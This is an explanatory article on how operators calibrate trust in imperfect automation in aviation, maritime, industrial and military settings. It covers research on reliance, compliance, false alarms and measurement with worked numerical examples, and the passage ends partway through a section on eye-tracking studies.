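# Trust calibration between operators and automation in military, maritime, industrial and aviation work

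## Operators, imperfect automation and calibrated trust

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. It is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Automation here means any machine function that senses, judges, advises or acts where a person otherwise would, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. Pilots, ship's officers, control-room operators and weapon crews all work with automation that is usually right and sometimes wrong. A wrong output usually looks the same as a right one, and the operator still has to decide how to respond.

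### Four operators

An airliner carries a collision avoidance system that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio sets that reply with identity and, usually, altitude) and works out whether any of them is coming too close. It issues two levels of advisory. A traffic advisory draws the crew's attention to another aircraft, while a resolution advisory gives the pilot a change or limit in vertical speed to avoid it. *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a different response to each. On a traffic advisory, the crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre on the advisory alone. In TCAS II, one version of the system, a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the projected closest approach, and the pilot must begin responding within 5 seconds for the system to provide safe separation.

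A ship's watch officer follows the ship's progress along its planned route on an electronic chart, which normally gets the ship's position from a satellite receiver. The officer can steer by the charted position alone or check it by taking a bearing on a lighthouse. The officer may have hours to do this, but often nothing prompts the check.

A control-room operator in a refinery or power station sees a list of alarms, each triggered by a measurement outside its limits. One blocked valve can disturb flow, pressure and temperature downstream, so a single fault may fill the list. The operator has to find the alarm that points to the cause among those triggered by its effects and perhaps one triggered by a broken sensor.

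Air-defence crews watch tracks, the moving symbols representing aircraft or missiles on a radar display. Software labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown, and the crew generally cannot see the object itself. If they accept a wrong "hostile" label, they may shoot down a civil aircraft or one from their own side. If they doubt a correct one, the attacker gets through.

### Trust and dependence

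Whether an operator acts on a machine's output does not by itself show whether they trust it. Most of the confusion in this field starts with treating action as proof of trust and inaction as proof of distrust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which the best-known later models build, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter. A ship's officer who already knew the ship's position for certain would not need to trust the chart, and if nothing depended on the position, the officer would risk nothing by trusting it.

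Dependence is the behaviour of acting on what the automation does or indicates. Lee and See call this "reliance", but researchers on alarms use that word more narrowly, to mean taking no action while an alarm is silent. They pair it with "compliance", which means acting as the alarm requires when it sounds. The term "dependence" avoids confusion between the two meanings of "reliance".

Some definitions of trust do not separate attitude from intention or behaviour. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely used. Other researchers go further and equate trust with the state of being at risk. Lee and See instead use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes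 an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude in this sequence. Workload, the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to use. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still not switch it on because setting it up takes longer than the task.

Operators may also follow automation because a rule requires it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Seeing a pilot climb in response to an advisory therefore reveals little about the pilot's trust, because the pilot may be convinced or may have doubts and be obeying the law. The same caution applies to any study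 that observes only what operators do. Questionnaires can also mislead, because they may record attitudes that don't affect how operators act.

### What trust can rest on

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record, reliability, predictability and ability to get the operator's task done. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

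Trust in automation can rest on its performance, process or purpose, and the electronic chart illustrates why it helps to have more than one of these. An officer may trust the chart because the ship's symbol has been in the right place on every voyage so far. This record of performance is good evidence about similar voyages. An officer who also knows that the position comes from a satellite receiver has process information, and can work out how a lost signal would affect the display without having experienced it. The chart's purpose also limits how far the officer should trust it, since a chart drawn for ocean passage is unfit for a narrow harbour entrance even if the software lets the user zoom in.

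People also infer from a system's long record of good performance that its method is sound, and they use what they know about its method to predict how it will perform. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be robust when it rests on several bases and can be volatile when it rests on only one. That would help explain why the same literature can describe trust in automation as both stubborn and fragile.

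Operators may already have some trust in a machine when they first use it. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, suggest that workers tend to assume from the outset that a new machine has a good purpose and, having seen none of its errors, commonly assume that it performs perfectly. They also think the 2004 framework needs extending because it dealt with what they call mechanical automation, which exchanges only task information with its user, whereas newer systems converse, negotiate and build rapport. Warnings, charts, alarm lists and track labels are mostly of the older kind, so the framework still fits them fairly well. When a system talks, operators can also form an attitude towards its manner, but a pleasant manner is not evidence that its answers are correct.

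### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Calibrating trust takes more than learning and believing a single figure for the machine's reliability, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose that an aid labels 100 radar tracks, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard, perhaps because the object is distant or the data patchy. The aid correctly labels 95% of the easy tracks, or 76, and 50% of the hard ones, or 10, so its overall accuracy is 86%. An operator who has learned this figure and applies it to every track trusts the aid 9 points too little on the easy tracks and 36 points too much on the hard ones. Because there are four times as many easy tracks, these errors cancel out on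 average, and a researcher who compared average trust with average reliability would miss both.

This operator lacks *resolution*, which is how precisely trust separates levels of capability. Calibration and resolution can fail independently, as four possible operators of the same aid show.

| Operator | Trust on easy tracks (aid right in 95%) | Trust on hard tracks (aid right in 50%) | Average trust over the 100 tracks |
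|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for everything | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Sees a difference, but a small one | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Sees the whole difference, but distrusts the aid | 75% | 30% | 66% |
| Matches trust to the case | 95% | 50% | 86% |

The second operator's trust varies by only 10 points while the aid's capability varies by 45, which is what Lee and See mean by poor resolution. The third operator knows precisely when the aid gets worse, and their trust varies by the full 45 points, but that trust is always at least 20 points too low.

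*Specificity* can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when a person holds separate levels of trust for a system's different functions and modes, and low when one level covers them all. Pilots need high functional specificity with the collision avoidance system because it will not issue a resolution advisory against an aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude, however close that aircraft comes. A pilot may have good reason to trust the system's advisories, but should not take the absence of an advisory as evidence that such traffic poses no threat. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in the system's reliability over time. If the hard tracks in the example all arrive during an hour of bad radar conditions, trust ought to fall for that hour and recover afterwards. An operator with low temporal specificity continues to base trust on the system's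 long-run average reliability during that hour.

Percentages make trust seem a little more precise than it is. Some theorists treat trust as the perceived probability that a system will be right in a given situation. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) attribute this view to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Lee and See treat trust more broadly, as an attitude that involves feeling as well as estimation, and a questionnaire answer of "six out of seven" cannot be converted into a probability of 86%. Percentages can describe what good trust would have to achieve, but they don't explain how people achieve it.

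The example does show the value of resolution. Suppose an unaided operator labels 90% of the easy tracks and 70% of the hard ones correctly. That is 72 plus 14, or 86 in 100, the same as the aid. Judging by overall accuracy, it makes no difference whether the operator or the aid decides. But an operator who uses the aid's labels for the easy tracks and their own for the hard ones gets 76 plus 14, or 90, right. The gain comes entirely from knowing which tracks are easy and which are hard, and a single reliability figure in a manual cannot provide that knowledge.

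### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for what goes wrong date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four categories. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, and false alarms are a common cause. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who remain, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse also encourages misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame operators too quickly.

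Dzindolet and colleagues use decision theory to define when operators depend on an aid too much or too little. A rational operator depends on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and otherwise ignores it. Disuse is ignoring the aid when a rational operator would depend on it, and misuse is depending on it when a rational operator would ignore it. The standard counts consequences as well as accuracy, so an operator may still be right to follow an aid that is probably wrong if the harm it guards against is grave and the precaution is easy to take.

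The standard also applies to the decision, not its outcome. In the example, 4 of the 80 easy tracks have wrong labels. An operator who accepts one of these labels with no sign that anything is unusual has made a sound decision but been unlucky. This is hard for investigators to keep in mind after an accident because they know which label was wrong, and the operator did not.

Poorly calibrated trust is only one cause of bad decisions about using automation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three errors that operators may make. They may not recognise that they can choose between the automated and manual options, they may misjudge the value of each option, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Poorly calibrated trust falls under the second error. Better calibration would do little for operators who never noticed that they had a choice,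 and it may not help those who know the aid is better but prefer to work by hand.

### Depending, verifying and ignoring

Faced with an output, an operator can depend on it, verify it or ignore it. Each can be the correct thing to do.

Operators are right to rely on automation when it is better placed to assess the situation than they are and there is no time to find out more. The clearest case is the resolution advisory from an aircraft's collision avoidance system. The FAA acknowledges that a crew may be unable to tell in real time whether the threat behind an advisory is valid. Looking out of the window may not settle the question, because the aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and its relative height is hard to judge by eye. Pausing to check also uses up part of the 15 to 35 seconds in which the advisory is useful.

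Verification means checking the output against other evidence before acting on it. It is worth doing when there is time, when the evidence is independent, and when the output has a fair chance of being wrong. In the labelling example, the aid makes 14 errors in 100 tracks, 10 of them among the 20 hard tracks. An operator who checks only the hard tracks does a fifth of the work and can catch about 70% of the errors. On the easy tracks, it takes an average of 20 checks to find one error. Independence is easy to overlook. Two screens that draw on the same satellite receiver will show the same error when the receiver is wrong, but the lighthouse bearing can reveal it. For the pilot, the traffic advisory is an instruction to verify. The system has detected nearby traffic, and the crew should look for it before a manoeuvre is needed.

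Ignoring an output can be negligent, but it is correct when the operator has good reason to think that the output carries no useful information, as with an alarm from a sensor that technicians have just disconnected, or when something more urgent contradicts it. Regulators differ somewhat on how much discretion to allow. The FAA accepts that a crew may decline a resolution advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can ensure separation themselves, while the CAA rule makes an exception only where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Under the FAA guidance, a stall warning, a windshear warning or a "Pull Up" alert from the terrain system also takes precedence over a resolution advisory, so a pilot who hears "Descend, descend" and then "Pull up" should disregard the first, even if the other aircraft is really there.

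## How trust changes with experience and how far it predicts behaviour

Operators revise their trust in a machine as they watch it work. Many of the experiments that first traced this in detail used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Pasteurisation heats a liquid enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it, which requires balancing flow and temperature. Operators could do this by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Over repeated trials, the experimenters introduced faults and asked operators how much they trusted the automation.

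### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray published two of these experiments in 1996. Their operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they judged the automation to be, and it fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that did not affect how well the plant ran. This loss of trust may be reasonable, because a harmless fault is still evidence about the controller's method, and the same fault might do damage in other conditions.

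Muir and Moray expected trust to grow from predictability to dependability and finally to faith, meaning confidence about situations the operator has not yet seen. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which describes a re-examination of their theory on a reprogrammed plant, reports that their results suggested the opposite order. That would fit the suggestion by Lucas and colleagues that workers initially assume a new machine performs perfectly.

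*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on a plant with three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published papers on this research in 1992 and 1994. In the first experiment, some faults were transient and others continuous. Their effects on trust spread over several trials, so trust could stay low after the controller was working properly again. This lag lowers temporal specificity, leaving trust too high just after a fault begins and too low just after a repair.

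In the second experiment, Lee studied how operators divided work between automatic and manual control. Their choices corresponded to their trust combined with their self-confidence, meaning their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. The rule usually drawn from this research is that people use automation more the further their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Suppose two operators both trust a controller at 7 out of 10, and a fault lowers their trust to 5. An operator with a self-confidence of 4 leaves the controller on, while one with a self-confidence of 6 takes over. The rule also helps explain why some operators kept using poor automation during faults when they could not manage the plant by hand.

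Lee's statistical model, which combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. These figures are very high for a study of behaviour and need careful interpretation. The model was a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones, so operators who tend to leave a controller as it is will be easy to predict. The individual biases also contributed to the fit. In a third experiment, which reproduced the result under different faults, Lee found that these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

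Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments to test whether the difference between trust and self-confidence predicts how much people use automation. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The same was true when participants had to detect hostile ships, although Patton collected the trust and self-confidence ratings only at the end. When a third experiment repeated the ship task, use depended on how heavy the workload felt and on changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence.

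Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Patton cites research in which people were often overconfident, especially on difficult tasks. Patton also cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between how accurately people performed a task by hand and their use of automation. An operator who trusts an aid the right amount may still switch it off because they overestimate their own performance.

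### Why a failure outweighs a success

In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) identify three patterns in earlier research on moment-to-moment trust. Trust depends heavily on its level a moment earlier, bad experiences change it more than good ones, and it tends to stabilise as a person keeps working with the same machine.

At least some of the extra weight operators give to failures is rational, because when a machine is usually right, its errors are more informative than its successes. Suppose an operator thinks a new aid is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, right 70% of the time. Since both are usually correct, a correct output multiplies the odds in favour of the good aid by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A mediocre aid is six times as likely to make an error (30% against 5%), so a single error divides those odds by six.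 It takes about six correct outputs to make up for one error.

People who expected the most from automation lost the most trust when it failed, according to research that Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite in *Understanding Is Key*.

An illustrative model shows where this asymmetry can lead. Let T be trust on a scale from 0 to 1. After a success T rises by 0.05(1 − T), a twentieth of the remaining distance to full trust. After a failure it falls by 0.30T, or 30% of its current level. Both rates are invented. If the machine's reliability is r, trust stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

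r × 0.05(1 − T) = (1 − r) × 0.30T

At 90% reliability this becomes 0.045(1 − T) = 0.03T, so T fluctuates around 0.60. One failure lowers it from 0.60 to 0.42, and it then takes eight successes to raise it above 0.60 again, while on average one trial in ten fails.

| Reliability of the machine | Level around which T settles |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.94 |

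If failures moved trust at the same 5% rate as successes, T would settle at the machine's reliability, so the whole shortfall comes from the difference between the two rates. People often underestimate an aid's reliability, as Patton notes, although they still use an aid that is 80% reliable more than one that is 60% reliable. The model also reproduces the effect of high expectations, because a failure lowers trust more than twice as much when the operator's trust is at 0.90 as when it is at 0.40.

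The same two rules can lead to overtrust. Sixty successes in a row raise T from 0.60 to 0.98, and a machine that is right 99% of the time has a better than even chance of producing such a run. An operator who has seen only that run has no experience of the machine failing.

A single number for trust leaves out what the operator remembers. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, argue that calibration needs no special mechanism beyond ordinary learning and memory. In their model a person stores each experience with an aid as a situation, a choice and an outcome. The strength of a memory is

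A = log(Σ t^−d) + noise

where each t is the time since one occurrence of that experience and d sets how fast memories fade. With d at 0.5 and time in trials, an occurrence one trial ago adds 1 to the sum, one four trials ago adds 0.5, and one a hundred trials ago adds 0.1. Recent and frequent experiences therefore count most. To make a new decision, the simulated operator recalls earlier cases, gives more weight to those that resemble the present one, and blends their outcomes into an expectation. If the expectation for the aid is higher than for the alternatives, the operator depends on the aid.

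Lebiere and colleagues developed the model with data from a task in which people searched for targets in overhead images. People could choose an automatic pointer, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander's pointer, which was always right but took five seconds. The model's overall expectation of the automatic pointer was similar to people's ratings of its reliability.

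Giving more weight to similar cases makes good resolution possible. If a display shows what separates a hard radar track from an easy one, the operator can learn a different expectation for each. Otherwise the memories blend, and the operator expects roughly the same accuracy for every track.

### Trust ratings and dependence

People who trust automation more depend on it only slightly more, on average. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that reported both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's 2023 dissertation reviewed the same question and gives figures. Across 14 articles, the average weighted correlation was 0.15, with individual values from −0.23 to 0.71. At that average, differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variance in dependence.

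The highest and lowest correlations both come from the pasteurisation plant. The 0.71 is from one of Muir and Moray's two experiments, and Patton lists −0.16 for the other. Each experiment had six operators, and with so few people a correlation of 0.71 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. Patton also takes three correlations between trust and use from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, all close to −0.2. Yet Lee's model of operators running the same sort of plant explained most of their behaviour.

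These results can all be right because Lee followed operators over time, while the review compared people with one another. Suppose one operator rates their trust at 4 out of 7 and uses an aid on 80% of trials, while another rates theirs at 5 and uses it on 60%. After the manufacturer improves the aid, the first operator moves to 5 and 85%, and the second to 6 and 65%. Trust and use rise together for each operator, but the more trusting one still uses the aid less. People also interpret rating scales differently, so two people with the same level of trust may give different ratings. That would weaken a correlation between people even if each person's ratings accurately tracked their own trust.

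Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that manipulated reliability. In these, higher reliability raised operators' trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their dependence on the automation. Patton also describes several studies in which reliability affected dependence partly through trust. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that this happens only when the operator faces an obvious choice and depending on the automation carries some risk. If they are right, experiments with little at stake may understate how much trust affects behaviour at work.

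A training course or new display designed to improve trust ratings may therefore raise them with little change in what operators do. Even if dependence rises too, that is an improvement only if operators had been using the automation too little. Patton accordingly argues that calibrating trust matters less if the purpose is to get dependence right. Trust can still affect the operator's experience, since someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for other tasks. It is therefore reasonable to collect trust ratings, but a programme meant to change dependence has to measure dependence as well.

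### Measuring trust and calibration

Questionnaires are the most direct measure of trust as an attitude. A widely used one, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 items answered on a seven-point scale. Wang and colleagues point out that such scales capture trust only at the moment of asking, and that asking repeatedly interrupts the task. Researchers also alter the questions, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that this can easily undermine a validated scale. Since a trust score cannot be read as a probability, researchers studying calibration can instead ask operators how often the aid is right, separately for easy and hard cases, and compare the answers with its record. This is a better test of what operators know about the aid, but it leaves out the parts of trust other than belief.

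Agreement rates measure dependence directly by recording how often operators accept an aid's output, but a rate that matches the aid's reliability can be misleading. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An operator agrees with 90 of its answers, but picks them without knowing which are wrong. On average, the operator will accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and correctly reject only 1. Together they score 82, compared with 90 for the aid alone. Researchers call this pattern probability matching. To learn anything about calibration, they have to count agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, which requires knowing each correct answer.

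Switching rates, or how often and for how long people turn automation on, are a suitable measure of trust in systems that control something rather than give advice. They show when operators change their minds, as in Lee's experiments, but they also reflect self-confidence, workload and the effort of switching.

Another approach is to record what information operators look up before they act. Patton's review includes a study of 45 people in which those who trusted an aid more also looked up more information before accepting or rejecting its suggestion (a correlation of 0.35), so more checking does not always mean less trust. Looking something up took effort in that study, which Patton thinks may make it different from a glance. The total amount of checking is a poor measure of calibration, which depends on whether operators check more when the aid is more likely to be wrong. A record of which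 cases they checked can show this.

Eye-trackers can record how often operators look at automation without interrupting them. In Lee's fourth experiment operators monitored untrusted automation more often, and Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, twice the strength of the one between trust and dependence. That average excludes the 45-person study; including it changes the figure to −0.14. The −0.31 figure is based on only three correlations from two studies with 41 participants in total, so Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust is tentative. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and also found that people looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance more. The relationship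 did not hold for trust in the automation's process or purpose.

Gaze also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. Patton describes one experiment in which people looked less at the automated task as workload rose, although their trust had not changed, and another in which they looked less even though their trust had fallen. Both groups probably looked less because they were busy.

Wang and colleagues tried to use machine learning to measure trust calibration from eye movements. Participants monitored a simulated map while an aid gave alerts at reliabilities between 50% and 90%, and they filled in a trust scale after every six tasks. The researchers estimated the ratings in between and trained a model to recognise overtrust and undertrust. They report effective performance, but had usable data from only 10 people. Because the model was trained on questionnaire ratings, some of them estimated,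 any flaws in the questionnaire also affect its results.

### Army aviators and rail signallers

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers using systems that were new to them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators did four tasks at once in a computer simulation: monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation when they liked, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

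Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation also gave higher trust ratings after the trials. Neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they delegated or whether they accepted prompts. Delegation depended much more on the type of task. Each task came up 68 times across the group, and the aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

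Task scores were 1.06 points higher when aviators used the automation for 10% more of the time, but workload ratings were no lower. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after handing tasks over to it.

A group of 17 is too small to show that trust had no effect, and could easily miss a correlation as small as the 0.15 in Patton's review. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Their trust may have been poorly calibrated, or the trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference. Ranes and colleagues think both levels may have been good enough for someone managing four tasks, in which case using them equally was sensible. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how well each aviator did each task by hand under the same load.

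Balfe and colleagues studied railway signallers who had worked with Automated Route Setting for at least five years. The system directs trains on parts of the British rail network, following the timetable and deciding which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers monitor it and can block it on a section of track or set a route before it does. The researchers watched 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, coding what they were doing every five seconds, and then gave them a questionnaire.

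The signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but individual sessions ranged from 1% to 19%. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less agreed more strongly with "I trust ARS" (t = 2.48, with 11 degrees of freedom). Given the group sizes, this is a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large. They also agreed more strongly with "I understand how ARS works" (t = 2.85, or about 1.6 standard deviations). The two groups did not differ significantly on the statements about competence, and trust did not differ between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

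These effect sizes are probably too high, because the comparison leaves out everyone in the middle. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Nine of those 57 comparisons passed the usual significance threshold, when about three would be expected to by chance. Intervention was also not a fixed habit, since one signaller, observed twice at the same smoothly running workstation, intervened far more on one occasion than on the other.

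Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. This could be true of differences between operators, but all 21 signallers used the same system, so its actual reliability could explain little of why some intervened more than others. The researchers also counted interventions without judging whether they were needed, so a signaller who intervened often may have distrusted the system too much or known exactly where it made poor decisions.

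The questionnaire gives some evidence that the signallers knew the limits of ARS. They all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Their average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral, which did not show how differently they judged it in the two conditions.

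## How false alarms and missed events change what operators do

An alarm turns a measurement that can take many values into a yes or a no. A pump, for example, vibrates a little in normal running and usually more when a bearing starts to fail. The vibration levels of healthy and failing pumps overlap, so wherever the designer sets the threshold, some healthy pumps will exceed it and some failing ones will stay below it. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

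Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for deciding when an alarm should sound. It separates the threshold, which is the reading that triggers the alarm, from sensitivity, which is how far apart the readings for, say, healthy and failing pumps lie. A better sensor can reduce both false alarms and misses, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Designers have generally favoured low thresholds, which produce many more false alarms than misses, according to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005).

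### How many alarms are true

A manufacturer can measure a device's hit rate, which is the share of events that trigger the alarm. But an operator who hears the alarm needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real event. This value depends heavily on how often the event occurs, known as the base rate.

Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, meaning the share of event-free periods in which the alarm sounds anyway. A period contains both an event and an alarm with probability bh, and an alarm without an event with probability (1 − b)f. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

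positive predictive value = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

Suppose an event occurs in 1% of periods, the hit rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. In 10,000 periods, 95 of the 100 events trigger the alarm, and the 9,900 periods without an event produce 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. The alarm is silent in the other 9,410 periods, and 5 of those contain an event, or about 1 in 1,900.

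The same device therefore warrants low trust when it sounds and high trust when it is silent.

The next table shows what happens if the designer moves this device's threshold. It assumes that readings with and without an event follow bell curves of equal width and that the base rate stays at 1%.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true | Silent periods that hide an event |
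|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 98% | 13% | 7% | 1 in 5,400 |
| As in the example | 95% | 5% | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 87% | 1.6% | 36% | 1 in 770 |
| One standard deviation higher | 74% | 0.4% | 65% | 1 in 380 |

With the highest threshold, most alarms are true, but the device misses 26 events in 10,000 periods instead of 5. If each missed event could sink a ship, the designer may reasonably choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

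Hazards are usually rare at work, but experimenters make them more common in the laboratory, as Schuler (2024) notes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. If half of all periods contained an event, 95% of the example device's alarms would be true, and one in 20 of its silent periods would contain an event. A volunteer in that experiment would need very different habits with the device from an engineer in an engine room where events are rare.

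Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a device's usefulness when events are rare. The example device is right in 95% of periods, but if someone disconnected it, it would give no alarms and so be right in the 99% of periods without an event.

### What each kind of error should do

Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, distinguished compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, an ideal operator's compliance would depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and their reliance only on the share of silences that are correct.

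When false alarms become more frequent, operators therefore have reason to comply less with alarms, but almost no reason to rely less on the system when it is silent. If the false-alarm rate in the example doubles to 10%, the share of alarms that are true falls from 16% to 9%, but the system still misses an event in only about one of every 1,800 silent periods.

Researchers can measure compliance by how often and how quickly people respond to an alarm. Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of doing nothing, so researchers often infer it from performance on a second task. People who rely on the alarm can ignore the gauges and give the second task their full attention. Someone who does that task badly while the alarm is silent is probably watching the gauges rather than relying on the alarm.

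### The unmanned aircraft and the difficult gauge

In 2006, Dixon and Wickens used a simulated unmanned aircraft to test how false alarms and missed events affect operators. Participants flew it between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures, with help from an aid that sounded an alert. Schuler reports that there were ten failures, that the error-prone aids produced either five false alarms or five misses, and that those aids were 67% reliable. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, list their reliability as 64% and include another aid at 80%.

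More misses affected only the measures of reliance, while more false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. The measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to give strong statistical evidence, so Dixon and Wickens ran a new experiment with McCarley, published in *Human Factors* in 2007. A technical report in the US defence archive describes the same study.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment with 32 students in four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid made 32 false alarms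 and no misses, and the other made 32 misses and no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Time to respond to a true alarm | Agreement with a correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 82% |

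Misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, but were less likely to agree with it when it stayed silent. When it was wrongly silent, they agreed with it only 5% of the time, so they were clearly reading the gauge themselves.

False alarms slowed students' responses to true alarms by more than a second. The students still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, and wrongly accepted 35% of the false ones. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid (a sensitivity score of 2.04 against 3.03, where 0 is guessing). Students whose aid was prone to missing failures scored 2.61, which did not differ significantly from the unaided group's score.

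In trials with no alarm and no failure, users of the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target with the joystick much less accurately than the group with the perfect aid. This was surprising because their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms had reduced users' reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms.

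The table complicates that conclusion. When the false-alarm-prone aid was correctly silent, students accepted its silence 92% of the time, almost the same rate as students with the perfect aid. If false alarms reduced their reliance, they did so by drawing attention to the gauge, with little effect on the final answer, so a study that recorded only answers would have missed the change.

### Where pilots looked

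Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. Wickens and colleagues recorded student pilots' gaze in a similar unmanned-aircraft simulation, for which 39 had volunteered. Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable by the researchers' count, but one made three false alarms and one miss, while the other made three misses and one false alarm.

While the alarm was silent and workload was low, pilots without an aid spent 13% of their time looking at the gauges. A perfect aid cut this to 5.7%, but the false-alarm-prone aid cut it only to 11.3%. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges 18.6% of the time, more than those with no aid.

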